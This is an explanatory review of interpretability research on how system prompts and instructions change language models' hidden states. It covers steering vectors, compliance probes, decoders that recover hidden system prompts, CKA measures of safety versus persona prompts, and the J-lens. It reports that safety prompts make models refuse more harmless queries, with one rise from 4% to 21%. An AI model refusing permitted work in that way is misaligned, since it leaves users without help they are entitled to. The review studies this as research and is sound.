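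Length was easier to adjust. As Stolfo and colleagues increased the strength of a vector made from requests to be brief, one answer shrank from 324 words to 23. At a moderate strength, the vector also helped Phi-3 follow written limits of one to five sentences. Side effects were mostly modest. The vectors lowered answer quality about as much as the written instructions did, though in a few cases the model repeated itself or produced nonsense.

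Stolfo and colleagues multiplied the vectors by the matrix that turns final hidden states into logits, to see what the vectors contained. The JSON vector produced high logits for "{" and "json". The vector for answering in Urdu produced high logits for "Islam" and "Pakistan", so it contained associations of the language as well as the request to use it. Averaging also loses detail. One instruction asked for a particular closing sentence that differed between prompts, and the vector probably did not capture the sentence each prompt required.

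The failure most relevant to the spider case came when Stolfo and colleagues tried to forbid words. Their vector for avoiding a word raised that word's logit, so adding it would have made the model more likely to use the word. They had to make a vector for including the word and subtract it instead. Models often do obey written prohibitions, so whatever turns the mention of a word into avoidance must be missing from the avoidance vector, which is an average difference at the last input token. It may stay at the prohibition's own positions, and the model may use it from there while writing.

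Stolfo and colleagues also took vectors from versions of Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions and added them to the base versions, which lack that training. The base versions followed instructions better with these vectors too, and the smaller one improved more than it did with its own vectors. This fits earlier findings that instruction training mostly strengthens mechanisms already in the model.

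Language models seem to have no single mechanism for following instructions. *Weight Patching* (2026) examines six kinds of IFEval instruction in Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The overall organisation of the processing was similar for all six, but most of the attention heads and neurons that mattered for one kind of instruction did not matter for the others.

### A direction that predicts compliance

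A hidden state might also show whether the model will comply. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, paired 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé, with five types of instruction, such as including or avoiding certain words. They ran the prompts through four open models (two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini) and trained a probe to predict, from the hidden state just before the answer began, whether the answer would satisfy the instruction.

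The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probe scored between 0.74 and 0.88, depending on the model, on tasks it wasn't trained on, but only between 0.50 and 0.56 on types of instruction it wasn't trained on. Training it on 25 types of instruction instead of five did not help.

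Heo and colleagues conclude that models may represent internally whether they will comply, in a way specific to each type of instruction. But if they pooled the five types, as their description suggests, a probe could also predict compliance better than chance just by recognising the type of instruction, because some types are easier to follow than others. Phi-3 Mini, for which the probe scored highest, followed every instruction of one type. A probe that relied on instruction type would do well on new tasks and fail on new types of instruction, which is what they found. Testing the probe within each type would distinguish the two explanations.

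Heo and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the hidden states. This raised compliance by two to six percentage points, with the largest gain in Mistral, from 58% to 64%. Random directions lowered it. They trained and tested the direction on the same prompts, though they mention that using separate prompts gave only slightly worse results. A bigger limitation is that they made the change in the last layer. If they added the vector to that layer's output, it could affect only the logits. It would then be a kind of logit bias, and the result would reveal little about how the model processes an instruction in earlier layers.

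To find out what the direction represents, Heo and colleagues took 20 prompts that forbade certain words and altered them by choosing a more familiar task, easing the instruction or rephrasing the whole prompt. In the two Llama models they examined, rephrasing shifted the hidden states along the direction more than the other changes did. They infer that compliance depends more on a prompt's wording than on its difficulty, which would explain why rewording a prompt can help. But they compared directions of movement, not rates of compliance, and 20 prompts of one type are a small basis for such a general claim.

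*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) comes closest to a replication. It tests whether one can predict compliance before the answer begins, across related versions of the same prompt. A probe on the last input token, trained on 200 successes and 200 failures, had some predictive value in two models but was "far from being a reliable predictor". This casts doubt on how much a model's hidden states reveal about whether it will comply. The prompt's familiarity to the model predicted compliance hardly better than chance, which is consistent with Heo and colleagues' finding that familiarity matters little.

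### Recovering a hidden system prompt

With both methods so far, researchers choose in advance what to look for. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model, the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about another model's hidden states. The decoder starts as a copy of the model it examines, which is Llama-3-8B-Instruct in most experiments. It receives hidden states from the original model's 15th layer as if they were its own input, followed by a question in ordinary language.

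The researchers trained the decoder by placing instructions such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before ordinary requests, recording the hidden states, and having the decoder answer questions such as how the assistant would speak. They built 16,732 training examples from personas, goals and supplied facts. In some examples, they withheld the hidden states at the instruction's positions, because the decoder could otherwise read the words there. In those cases, the decoder had to rely on the information that attention had carried from the instruction into the request.

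In the main test, a hidden system prompt told the model to pretend to be a particular person. The person came from either an easy list of 25 varied figures or a hard list of 25 scientists, none of whom had appeared in the decoder's training. The user's messages were the same for every persona, and the decoder received only the hidden states on those messages. GPT-4 then matched the decoder's answer to a name on the list.

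| Model size | Varied figures | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 30% | 12% |
| 3 billion weights | 96% | 88% |
| 8 billion weights | 100% | 92% |

Random guessing would be right 4% of the time. Pan and colleagues also had GPT-4 guess the persona from the written conversation, including the model's replies. The decoder did better than GPT-4 by 2.7 percentage points on the easy list and 18.7 on the hard one. After a wrong guess, the method being tested received another conversation, so the results may overstate what a single conversation reveals.

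Since the user's words never changed, any difference in the hidden states on those words came from the system prompt. In these models, a persona prompt altered how the model represented the user's message before it wrote anything. This is strong evidence against the idea that an instruction affects only the hidden states at its own positions until the model has to choose its words. But a persona affects almost everything a model writes, and a ban on one word might change the hidden states much less. Recovering an instruction from the hidden states also shows only that they encode it.

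Pan and colleagues used the decoder to change the model's behaviour by adjusting its weights until the decoder described it as unbiased. The gap between the probabilities the model assigned to stereotyped sentences and to their neutral counterparts fell from 4.05 to 3.70 on a logarithmic scale. A written instruction to pretend to be unbiased reduced the gap only to 3.95, and it increased the share of pairs in which the model rated the stereotyped sentence as more probable from 64.3% to 67.9%. This result is discouraging for an employer hoping to remove a learned bias with a sentence in the prompt, though it comes from one small model.

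Later work has made such decoders more general. *Activation Oracles* (2025) criticises earlier versions for being tested only on tasks close to their training. It trains decoders on more varied tasks and also tests them on quite different ones. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), these decoders were trained on about a million examples, including some questions about system prompts. The decoder receives only the direction of each hidden state, rescaled to the length of its own vectors.

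A decoder can give a fluent answer that has no basis in the hidden states, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. It can also miss information that the hidden states contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that decoders trained further on a model's hidden states can develop blind spots for particular concepts. The hidden states may therefore contain traces of a system prompt even if a decoder finds none.

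## How many layers a system prompt changes

When a decoder recovers a hidden persona from the user's words, we learn that the system prompt changed the hidden states there, but not by how much or at which layers. Usama and Chang tried to measure both in 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 20 system prompts, four in each of five categories, and paired each with 100 queries covering factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and instruction following. They also ran every query without a system prompt and compared the two runs layer by layer.

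### Comparing two sets of hidden states

Their measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) used to compare layers of different networks. Let *X* be a table of the hidden states at one layer without the system prompt, with a row for each token and a column for each entry of the vectors. *Y* is the same table with the system prompt. The two tables must have matching rows, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains, so the rows are presumably the tokens of the user's query. After subtracting each column's average from that column,

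CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the tokens are arranged in the same way relative to each other in both runs, even if the whole arrangement has been moved, rotated or uniformly enlarged.

Usama and Chang averaged CKA over the 100 queries and counted a layer as changed if the average fell below 0.95. They call the share of changed layers "penetration". To justify the threshold, they report that comparisons under identical prompts average 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, and say that 0.95 is about 300 standard deviations lower. The correct figure is about 16, since (0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003 ≈ 15.7. That margin is still wide enough to rule out noise, but we can't infer from it how far CKA falls when someone adds an irrelevant sentence to the prompt.

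The choice of threshold also matters because, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out, CKA values have no intuitive meaning. Among the 14 smaller models, penetration ranges from 0% to 54.5% with a threshold of 0.90 and from 10.3% to 81.8% with a threshold of 0.99, but the ranking of the models hardly changes.

### Results for 17 models

The categories differed widely in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

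| Category | One of its four prompts | Average penetration |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "You must always refuse requests related to violence, hacking, or illegal activities." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

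The gap between persona and safety prompts also appeared in the largest models. The figures were 81.5% for persona prompts and 9.1% for safety prompts in Llama-3.1-70B, and 33.0% and 5.1% in Qwen-2.5-72B. Prompt length does not explain the gap, because the safety prompts were slightly longer on average.

Across all prompts, penetration ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. In 14 of the 17 models, the changes extended well beyond the first and last few layers, contrary to the shallow hypothesis. Larger models did not consistently show more penetration. In the Qwen 2.5 family, penetration rose to 18.8% at 14 billion parameters and then levelled off, while in the Llama family it kept rising, to 64.2% at 70 billion. Comparisons between families are less reliable because each family has its own chat template. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the user supplies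 none, so the baseline already contains one.

Usama and Chang also seem to misdescribe their overall figures as penetration averaged over the 20 prompts. For Llama-3.1-70B, an average of 64.2% would require the minimal prompts to reach at least 30%, even if the format and domain prompts changed every layer. They probably averaged CKA over the prompts before counting layers, which lets a few prompts with large effects dominate the result.

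Among the personas, penetration was 61.2% for the Shakespearean actor and 36.2% for the kindergarten teacher. Usama and Chang suggest that penetration depends on how far the requested behaviour departs from the model's usual style. The domain prompts fit this explanation. "You are a physics professor at MIT" also assigns a persona, but it requires less change in how the model answers a general question.

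To relate penetration to behaviour, they measured how much each model's answers varied across the prompts, using ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the word sequences they share. Models with higher penetration tended to give more varied answers, with a rank correlation of 0.761 on a scale from −1 to 1. For the 14 smaller models, they report a correlation of 0.745 with a *p*-value of 0.009. That correlation across 14 models would give a *p*-value of about 0.002. The reported 0.009 fits 11 models, so it may come from an earlier stage of the work.

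Usama and Chang conclude that models reliably detect a safety prompt but do not deeply act on it. In their view, safety prompts work as late filters and do not change the core computation, which would explain why jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards) still work.

### A safety prompt with nothing to do

Most of these safety prompts apply only to dangerous requests. Usama and Chang describe their 100 queries as domain-general, and the only queries they list are ten programming tasks from another test. Some of the 100 may have been harmful, but nothing in their description suggests that many were. On harmless queries, most of these safety prompts would have little effect even if the model followed them. The Shakespearean actor prompt, by contrast, requires verse in every answer.

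Averaging over queries would hide a rare effect. If a safety prompt lowered CKA to 0.5 on five harmful queries out of 100 and left it at 0.99 on the rest, the average would be about 0.966, and the layer would count as unchanged.

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested safety prompts on 100 harmful and 100 harmless queries. The queries were matched in pairs of similar length, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. With the official safety prompt for Llama 2, the share of harmful queries that Orca 2 complied with fell from 54% to 2%. Results varied among the eight models, and a shortened version of the prompt only reduced one Mistral model's compliance from 65% to 55%. The prompts also made models refuse more harmless queries. With the official prompt, the share that Llama 2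 refused rose from 4% to 21%.

Zheng and colleagues then examined the hidden state at the last input token, after the final layer. The models already distinguished harmful from harmless queries without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably sharpen the distinction. The prompts moved the hidden states for both kinds of query in similar directions, usually towards refusal. The researchers also trained prompt vectors to move harmful queries towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. On a separate set of harmful requests, compliance was 10.3% with the written Llama 2 prompt and 1.4% with the trained vectors. A prompt can therefore change behaviour considerably by shifting hidden states along a few directions. But the final layer's states feed directly into the logits, so these results don't show how early the shift begins.

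Evidence from outputs alone points the same way. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, asked whether prompts make models better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones or just more willing to refuse. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and *F* the share of safe ones. Their two measures are

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

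*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A higher *d*′ means the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed direct answers. The average *c* was 0.30 under the first and 0.55 under the second. If *d*′ stayed at 2.4, this difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The prompts changed *d*′ less, and the direction of the change varied between models. These results are weaker because a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the responses, and because the three most capable models received only about 30 requests each in this part of the work.

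These findings partly support Usama and Chang, because a safety prompt seems to leave the model's recognition of harm largely unchanged. But the model could already recognise harm, and the deployer wanted it to act on that recognition, so its greater readiness to refuse harmful queries is the intended effect. The model also refuses more harmless queries, which suggests that the prompt's effect is less selective than its wording.

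### Changes that CKA misses

CKA could also miss a strong effect on a harmful query. Suppose a query has four tokens with the hidden states (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and the model refuses when the second entry is high. If a safety prompt adds 5 to the second entry at every token, the model may refuse, but CKA stays at exactly 1. This is because CKA subtracts each entry's average across tokens, which removes any shift that all the tokens share. If the prompt adds 5 only at the last token, just before the answer, CKA is still 0.9996, because the first entry is larger and dominates the calculation.

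The same problem affects Usama and Chang's prediction that steering will produce more penetration than any system prompt. If steering adds the same vector at every position, CKA cannot detect the change at the layer where it is made, and only later layers could show an effect.

Tests on real networks confirm that CKA depends mostly on the largest directions of variation. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, removed directions one by one from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with the smallest. They had to remove 97% of the directions before the CKA difference exceeded that between two training runs of the same model. By then, the accuracy of a probe for positive or negative sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). When *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed only the largest direction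 from artificial data, CKA fell from 1 to 0.27.

CKA can also fall when little that matters has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) show that one can often manipulate its value without substantially changing what a network does. High penetration for persona prompts therefore doesn't prove that the model reasons differently, although the changes in style make some internal difference likely.

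Short queries can also inflate CKA. When vectors have far more entries than there are tokens, CKA can be close to 1 even for two unrelated sets of random vectors. Corrections exist, but *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that no estimator of CKA is unbiased.

Usama and Chang checked CKA against two other measures. It agreed almost perfectly with Procrustes distance, which compares two arrangements after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. But Procrustes distance has a similar weakness. In the BERT test, it detected the loss of directions only after about 85% of them were removed. CKA was almost uncorrelated with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the vectors. Usama and Chang expected this because cosine similarity does not account for how tokens are arranged relative to one another. Cosine similarity might also have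 detected shifts that CKA does not measure.

Their most striking result concerns the permissive prompt "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." They plotted CKA layer by layer for this prompt and for the restrictive safety prompts, and the two curves had an average correlation of 0.997. They infer that the prompts engage "near-identical computational pathways". But the curves record only how much the hidden states changed at each layer, and Usama and Chang's own mathematics shows why that is not enough. If *E* is the change in the centered hidden states, they derive

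1 − CKA ≤ 2‖*E*‖² / ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ + smaller terms

For small changes, the drop in CKA depends on the square of the change, so *E* and −*E* lower it by almost the same amount. A prompt that pushes the model towards refusal and one that pushes it away could therefore produce the same curve. The correlation also doesn't depend on the overall size of the changes, so two curves could correlate strongly even if one prompt had ten times the effect of the other. If some layers react more than others to any added text, many pairs of prompts would have similar curves. Usama and Chang give no comparable figure for a safety prompt and a persona.

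They explain the similarity with a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in the hidden states mediates refusal. This explanation may be right, but it weakens their conclusion about safety prompts. If one direction determines whether a model refuses, a prompt can control refusal without changing much else.

The paper's statistical comparison is also not evidence that safety prompts change as little as minimal ones, because it only failed to find a difference among 14 very different models. The reported *p*-value for the difference is 1.000, after correcting for multiple comparisons. Five categories make ten pairs, and the standard correction multiplies each *p*-value by ten and caps it at 1, so the uncorrected value could have been as low as 0.1.

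### The probe and the patches

A model has registered an instruction if researchers can decode it from the model's hidden states. The instruction reorganises the computation if it changes how the model processes the user's query. To test for registration, Usama and Chang trained a probe at each layer of the 14 smaller models to identify a prompt's category from the difference between the hidden states with and without the prompt. The probes averaged 97.8% accuracy, and at least 85% at every layer, compared with 21% by chance.

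They tested the probes with five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the samples and tests on the rest, but they don't mention keeping the samples from each prompt together. If they divided the samples at random, the training data included every prompt, and the probes could succeed by memorising each prompt's trace without finding anything that safety prompts have in common. When Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether models represent a text as human or AI-written, he kept all versions of the same original text together so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the topic. The equivalent here would be to test the probes on prompts left out of training.

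Despite this flaw, the probes show that safety prompts changed the hidden states in layers where CKA barely moved. The gap between registering an instruction and reorganising the computation may therefore exist partly because the probes are more sensitive than CKA.

Usama and Chang used activation patching to test whether the layers with low CKA affect behaviour. In the five layers with the lowest CKA, they replaced the hidden states with those from the run without a system prompt, and they did the same for the five layers with the highest CKA. They measured how much each patch changed the share of code-like lines in answers to ten programming queries. Patching the low-CKA layers had the larger effect in 16 of the 17 models. In the three largest models, it changed the share by more than 0.42, compared with less than 0.03 for the high-CKA layers.

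This test concerns the format of code, so it doesn't show whether safety prompts affect refusal. Some of the contrast is also to be expected, because replacing hidden states with similar ones should have little effect. Depth may explain some of the contrast too. In Phi-3.5, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and all but the largest Qwen model, CKA fell most steeply in the last 6% of the layers, so the patched layers were probably later than the control layers. After a late patch, the model has few layers left in which to attend to the system prompt again. This objection is weaker for Mistral and InternLM, where CKA fell most steeply in the first 6%.

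*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* shows that patching only the last token before the answer in Llama-3.1-8B almost never changed the answer in early layers, and began to change it only in later ones. Patching tokens that were the same in both prompts never changed the answer, so patching was not itself disruptive.

Usama and Chang counted any change in the share of code, in either direction, so a patch that garbled the output could pass their test. *Test, then Route* (2026) guards against this by counting a changed answer only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. It also calculates how much of the difference between two runs a patch transfers:

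*R* = (*D*patched − *D*base) / (*D*donor − *D*base)

Here *D* is the difference between the two answers' logits, and the donor is the run that supplies the replacement states. *R* is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it transfers the whole difference.

A change may begin in earlier layers than the ones that change most. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) reports that patching had the strongest effects in feed-forward layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11. Patching the first feed-forward layer only at the token that named the persona had almost the same effect as patching it at every position. A fall in CKA in late layers could therefore be the accumulated result of a change that began in early ones.

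### Measuring a safety prompt at work

A better study would use matched harmful and harmless queries. It could read the hidden state at the last input token after every layer, as *RAS* (2026) does for safe requests, unsafe requests and jailbreaks. If *r* measures how far that state extends towards refusal, the key quantity at each layer is

(rise in *r* for harmful queries) − (rise in *r* for harmless queries)

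where each rise is the difference the safety prompt makes. Suppose the prompt raises *r* from 2 to 6 for harmful queries. If it also raises *r* from 0 to 4 for harmless ones, the result is 0, and the prompt has only made the model readier to refuse. If *r* rises from 0 to 1 for harmless queries, the result is 3, and the prompt's effect depends on harm, as its author intended. The first layer with a clearly positive result would suggest where that dependence begins.

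The study would also need control prompts, such as an irrelevant sentence of the same length and a sentence that mentions violence and hacking without asking the model to refuse anything. To claim that a safety prompt does no more than a minimal one, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a difference counts as negligible.

Studies of how many layers a system prompt changes should also look beyond the words of the query. Laubrock compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and swapped hidden states between the two versions. From the middle layers on, swapping the states at positions after the text transferred the change in the models' judgments about authorship, but swapping those at the text itself did not. If system prompts work similarly, a comparison restricted to the user's words would miss much of their effect.

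Usama and Chang present low penetration as an explanation for jailbreaks, but they did not attack any of their models. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring the penetration of the same safety prompt on harmful queries in all 17 models and trying the same jailbreaks on each. If the explanation is right, models with higher penetration should resist more attacks.

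## What hidden states hold that the text does not show

CKA measures how much a system prompt changes a model's hidden states, but not what the model computes in them. To test whether an instruction leaves the important reasoning unchanged, researchers have to identify the steps of that reasoning, including those that do not appear in the model's output. One group of methods for finding these steps translates hidden states into words using the model's own output matrix.

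### From the logit lens to the J-lens

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix directly to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. The model itself uses this matrix only on its final vector. Stolfo and colleagues applied the matrix to their steering vectors in the same way.

The logit lens works well in the last layers, where hidden states already resemble the final vector. In lower layers, the model may represent the same concept along a different direction, which makes the results hard to read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" lower down. The tuned lens is meant to fix this by adding a correction for each layer. Because the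 corrections are trained to match the model's eventual prediction, the tuned lens predicts the answer well but is poor at showing the steps before it. On the Mars question, it gave "red" from 38% of the way up the stack.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. These directions need not correspond to words, so the dictionary can include one for section headings in academic papers. But training the autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and researchers then have to work out what each direction means, usually from the texts that activate it most.

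Gurnee and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who made this comparison, developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find the words that a hidden state would make the model more likely to write, now or later. Let *h*ₜ be the hidden state at position *t* after some layer, and *f*ₛ the final vector at the same or a later position *s*. The Jacobian ∂*f*ₛ/∂*h*ₜ is a matrix that records how much each entry of *f*ₛ changes when each entry of *h*ₜ changes slightly. The lens uses its average,

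*J* = average of ∂*f*ₛ / ∂*h*ₜ over all *t*, all *s* ≥ *t*, and 1,000 sample texts

In any one text, the Jacobian reflects both what a direction generally makes the model say and how the model happens to be using it there. Averaging keeps the general part. Each layer has its own *J*, and the lens turns a hidden state from that layer into a ranked list of tokens:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*Jh*))

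Here *U* is the output matrix, norm is the rescaling the model applies before *U*, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Replacing *J* with the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives the logit lens.

Suppose vectors have two entries, and in the final layer the first entry raises the logit of "spider" and the second raises the logit of "web". Suppose also that a middle layer stores the concept of a spider in the second entry, and later layers on average swap the two. The logit lens would read the middle-layer state *h* = (0, 3) as "web". The matrix *J* represents the average swap and has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so *Jh* is (3, 0), and the J-lens correctly reads "spider".

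On all six sets of test prompts with known unspoken steps, the J-lens found those steps more reliably than the other two lenses, but it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Its lists were mostly noise in the first third of the layers and showed just the next token in the last few. From about 38% to 92% of the way up, they often included concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

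### The J-space

The J-lens assigns a vector to every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than entries in a hidden state, so combining enough of these vectors could produce almost any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many can be combined. Their J-space contains every weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space component of a hidden state is the nearest vector in the J-space, and the remainder is the hidden state minus that component.

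About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once in the middle layers, but many of them describe the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-lens picked up only about six of the words it had read so far at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. The J-space component accounted for at most 10% of the variance in hidden states.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests why a word's direction is connected to reasoning. His explanation appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited and published. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which of them will be needed. Many later processes might use "basketball",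 so it is efficient to store the concept along one consistent direction. Some of those processes end with the model writing the word, which would tend to align the direction with the word's effect on the output.

### Steps the model never writes

The J-lens shows which words a hidden state favours, but it doesn't establish that the model reasons with them. The spider experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 legs to 6, tested this. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. To replace it with "ant", Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of each of the two J-lens vectors the hidden state contained and switched the amounts. If *V* has the two vectors as its columns, *c* lists the two amounts and *c*′ lists them in reverse order, the new hidden state is

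*h*′ = *h* + *V*(*c*′ − *c*)

A state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and nothing else about it would change. They made this swap at every token position.

By construction, the vector for "ant" makes the model more likely to write "ant". If the vector did nothing else, the swap should have produced "ant". The model wrote "6" instead, so later layers must have used the concept to look up another fact.

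They repeated the test on 50 questions with a known intermediate step, each time replacing that step with a random alternative of the same type. The model's top answer changed to match the alternative in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model identified the country or animal first and used it to find the answer. The two swaps should work at about the same depth if the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", so that swapping it also swapped the answer. They should also work at about the same depth if, as Nanda considers, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne combined a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and reached Paris without first identifying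 France.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the hidden state. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the hidden states over prompts that implied it through different clues, and subtracted the average for all the concepts. This gave them a vector for the concept that didn't depend on the J-lens. They then split it into a J-space component, typically 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 two-step questions, they swapped one part or the other:

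| What they swapped | Answers that changed to fit the new concept |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space component only | 61% |
| Remainder only | 28% |
| Remainder only, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 6% |

In the last condition, they held the J-lens amounts for words related to the original concept at their normal values. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But they fixed only those amounts, so the test does not show what would happen if nothing in the J-space could change.

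Silent steps can also include planning. When Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the line, which ended in "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the wording before it.

Another example is more relevant to instructions. The prompt described earlier choices between A and B and whether the last one had made the model happy or sad. It included an instruction to consider whether to repeat or switch before answering with a single letter. Although the prompt mentioned both strategies, the lens strongly showed only the one that fitted the outcome. Swapping the strategies reversed the model's choice in both directions. The model carried out a procedure described in the prompt, but its only visible output was one letter. To tell whether the instruction caused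 this reasoning, we would need to test the same prompt without the sentence about repeating or switching, since the model might have reasoned this way without it.

### Arithmetic, layer by layer

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and followed three numbers through the layers at the last token.

1. The model has to add 4 and 17 first. The result, 21, reached the top of the J-lens list about 71% of the way up the stack.
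2. It then has to double 21. The result, 42, reached the top about eight percentage points higher.
3. Finally, it has to add 7. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the last layers.

All three numbers were absent from the lists in the first third of the layers, then rose together before separating in this order. Activation patching showed that the numbers affected the calculation at the same depths, although the model wrote only "49". The patching was needed because a list alone cannot show that the model used 21 to obtain 42.

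Asking the model how it reached its answer might not reveal these steps. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier Anthropic research in which a model's description of how it added numbers bore little resemblance to how it had actually added them.

### One concept, many uses

If the J-space stores a concept for general use, swapping that concept for another in the same way should work whatever the question. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, illustrates this with four questions about France. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space in the same way each time, Claude gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan.

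The full experiment tested 48 swaps each for countries, months, animals and number words. The swap worked best with countries, where it produced the right answer for the new concept in 42 of the 48 trials, and it never did so with number words. It succeeded in 76 of all 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may store them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the number words. Until someone can tell these two possibilities apart, a failed swap is weak evidence that the model did not use a concept.

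### What bypasses the J-space

Some tasks use information without passing it through the J-space, even when the J-space also contains it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, then replaced that language with another in the J-space. The results for a Spanish passage, with French as the replacement, were as follows.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
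|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in every kind of task, so a readout can show the right concept during a task that does not depend on it.

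The researchers made this swap only at the tokens of the question and left the passage unchanged. The model could have continued in Spanish by attending to the Spanish words in the passage. It could have used the same words to name the language, but its answer followed the swap instead. The model therefore seems to get the language from different places for the two kinds of task.

A second experiment used text broken into lines of roughly equal width. To continue it, a model has to track how many characters it has written on each line. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46". Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the same swap changed the answer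 from "F" to "S". The swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines, but it had little to exchange because the J-lens showed no counts during that task. The absence of the numbers is therefore better evidence than the failure of the swap.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the unaffected tasks as automatic and the others as flexible. A task is flexible, in their sense, when the model has to pass information to whatever process the prompt requires. They acknowledge that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will be automatic or flexible. They also suggest defining automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass it.

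When the employer tells a model to disregard an applicant's sex, the J-lens could therefore mislead by showing "woman" when the ranking doesn't depend on it, or by showing nothing when a well-practised association outside the J-space affects the ranking. The instruction might also change what the model would say about the applicant's sex without changing how the model uses it, just as the swap changed which language Claude named but not the one it wrote in. No experiment described here tests that possibility with an instruction.

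### Removing the strongest J-space content

Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space content in bulk, by taking the ten most active J-lens vectors out of the hidden state at each position over a range of layers. They spared the vectors for the ten tokens most likely to come next, so that the test would affect silent reasoning more than word choice. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Predictions of ordinary text changed much less, and the model still wrote fluently.

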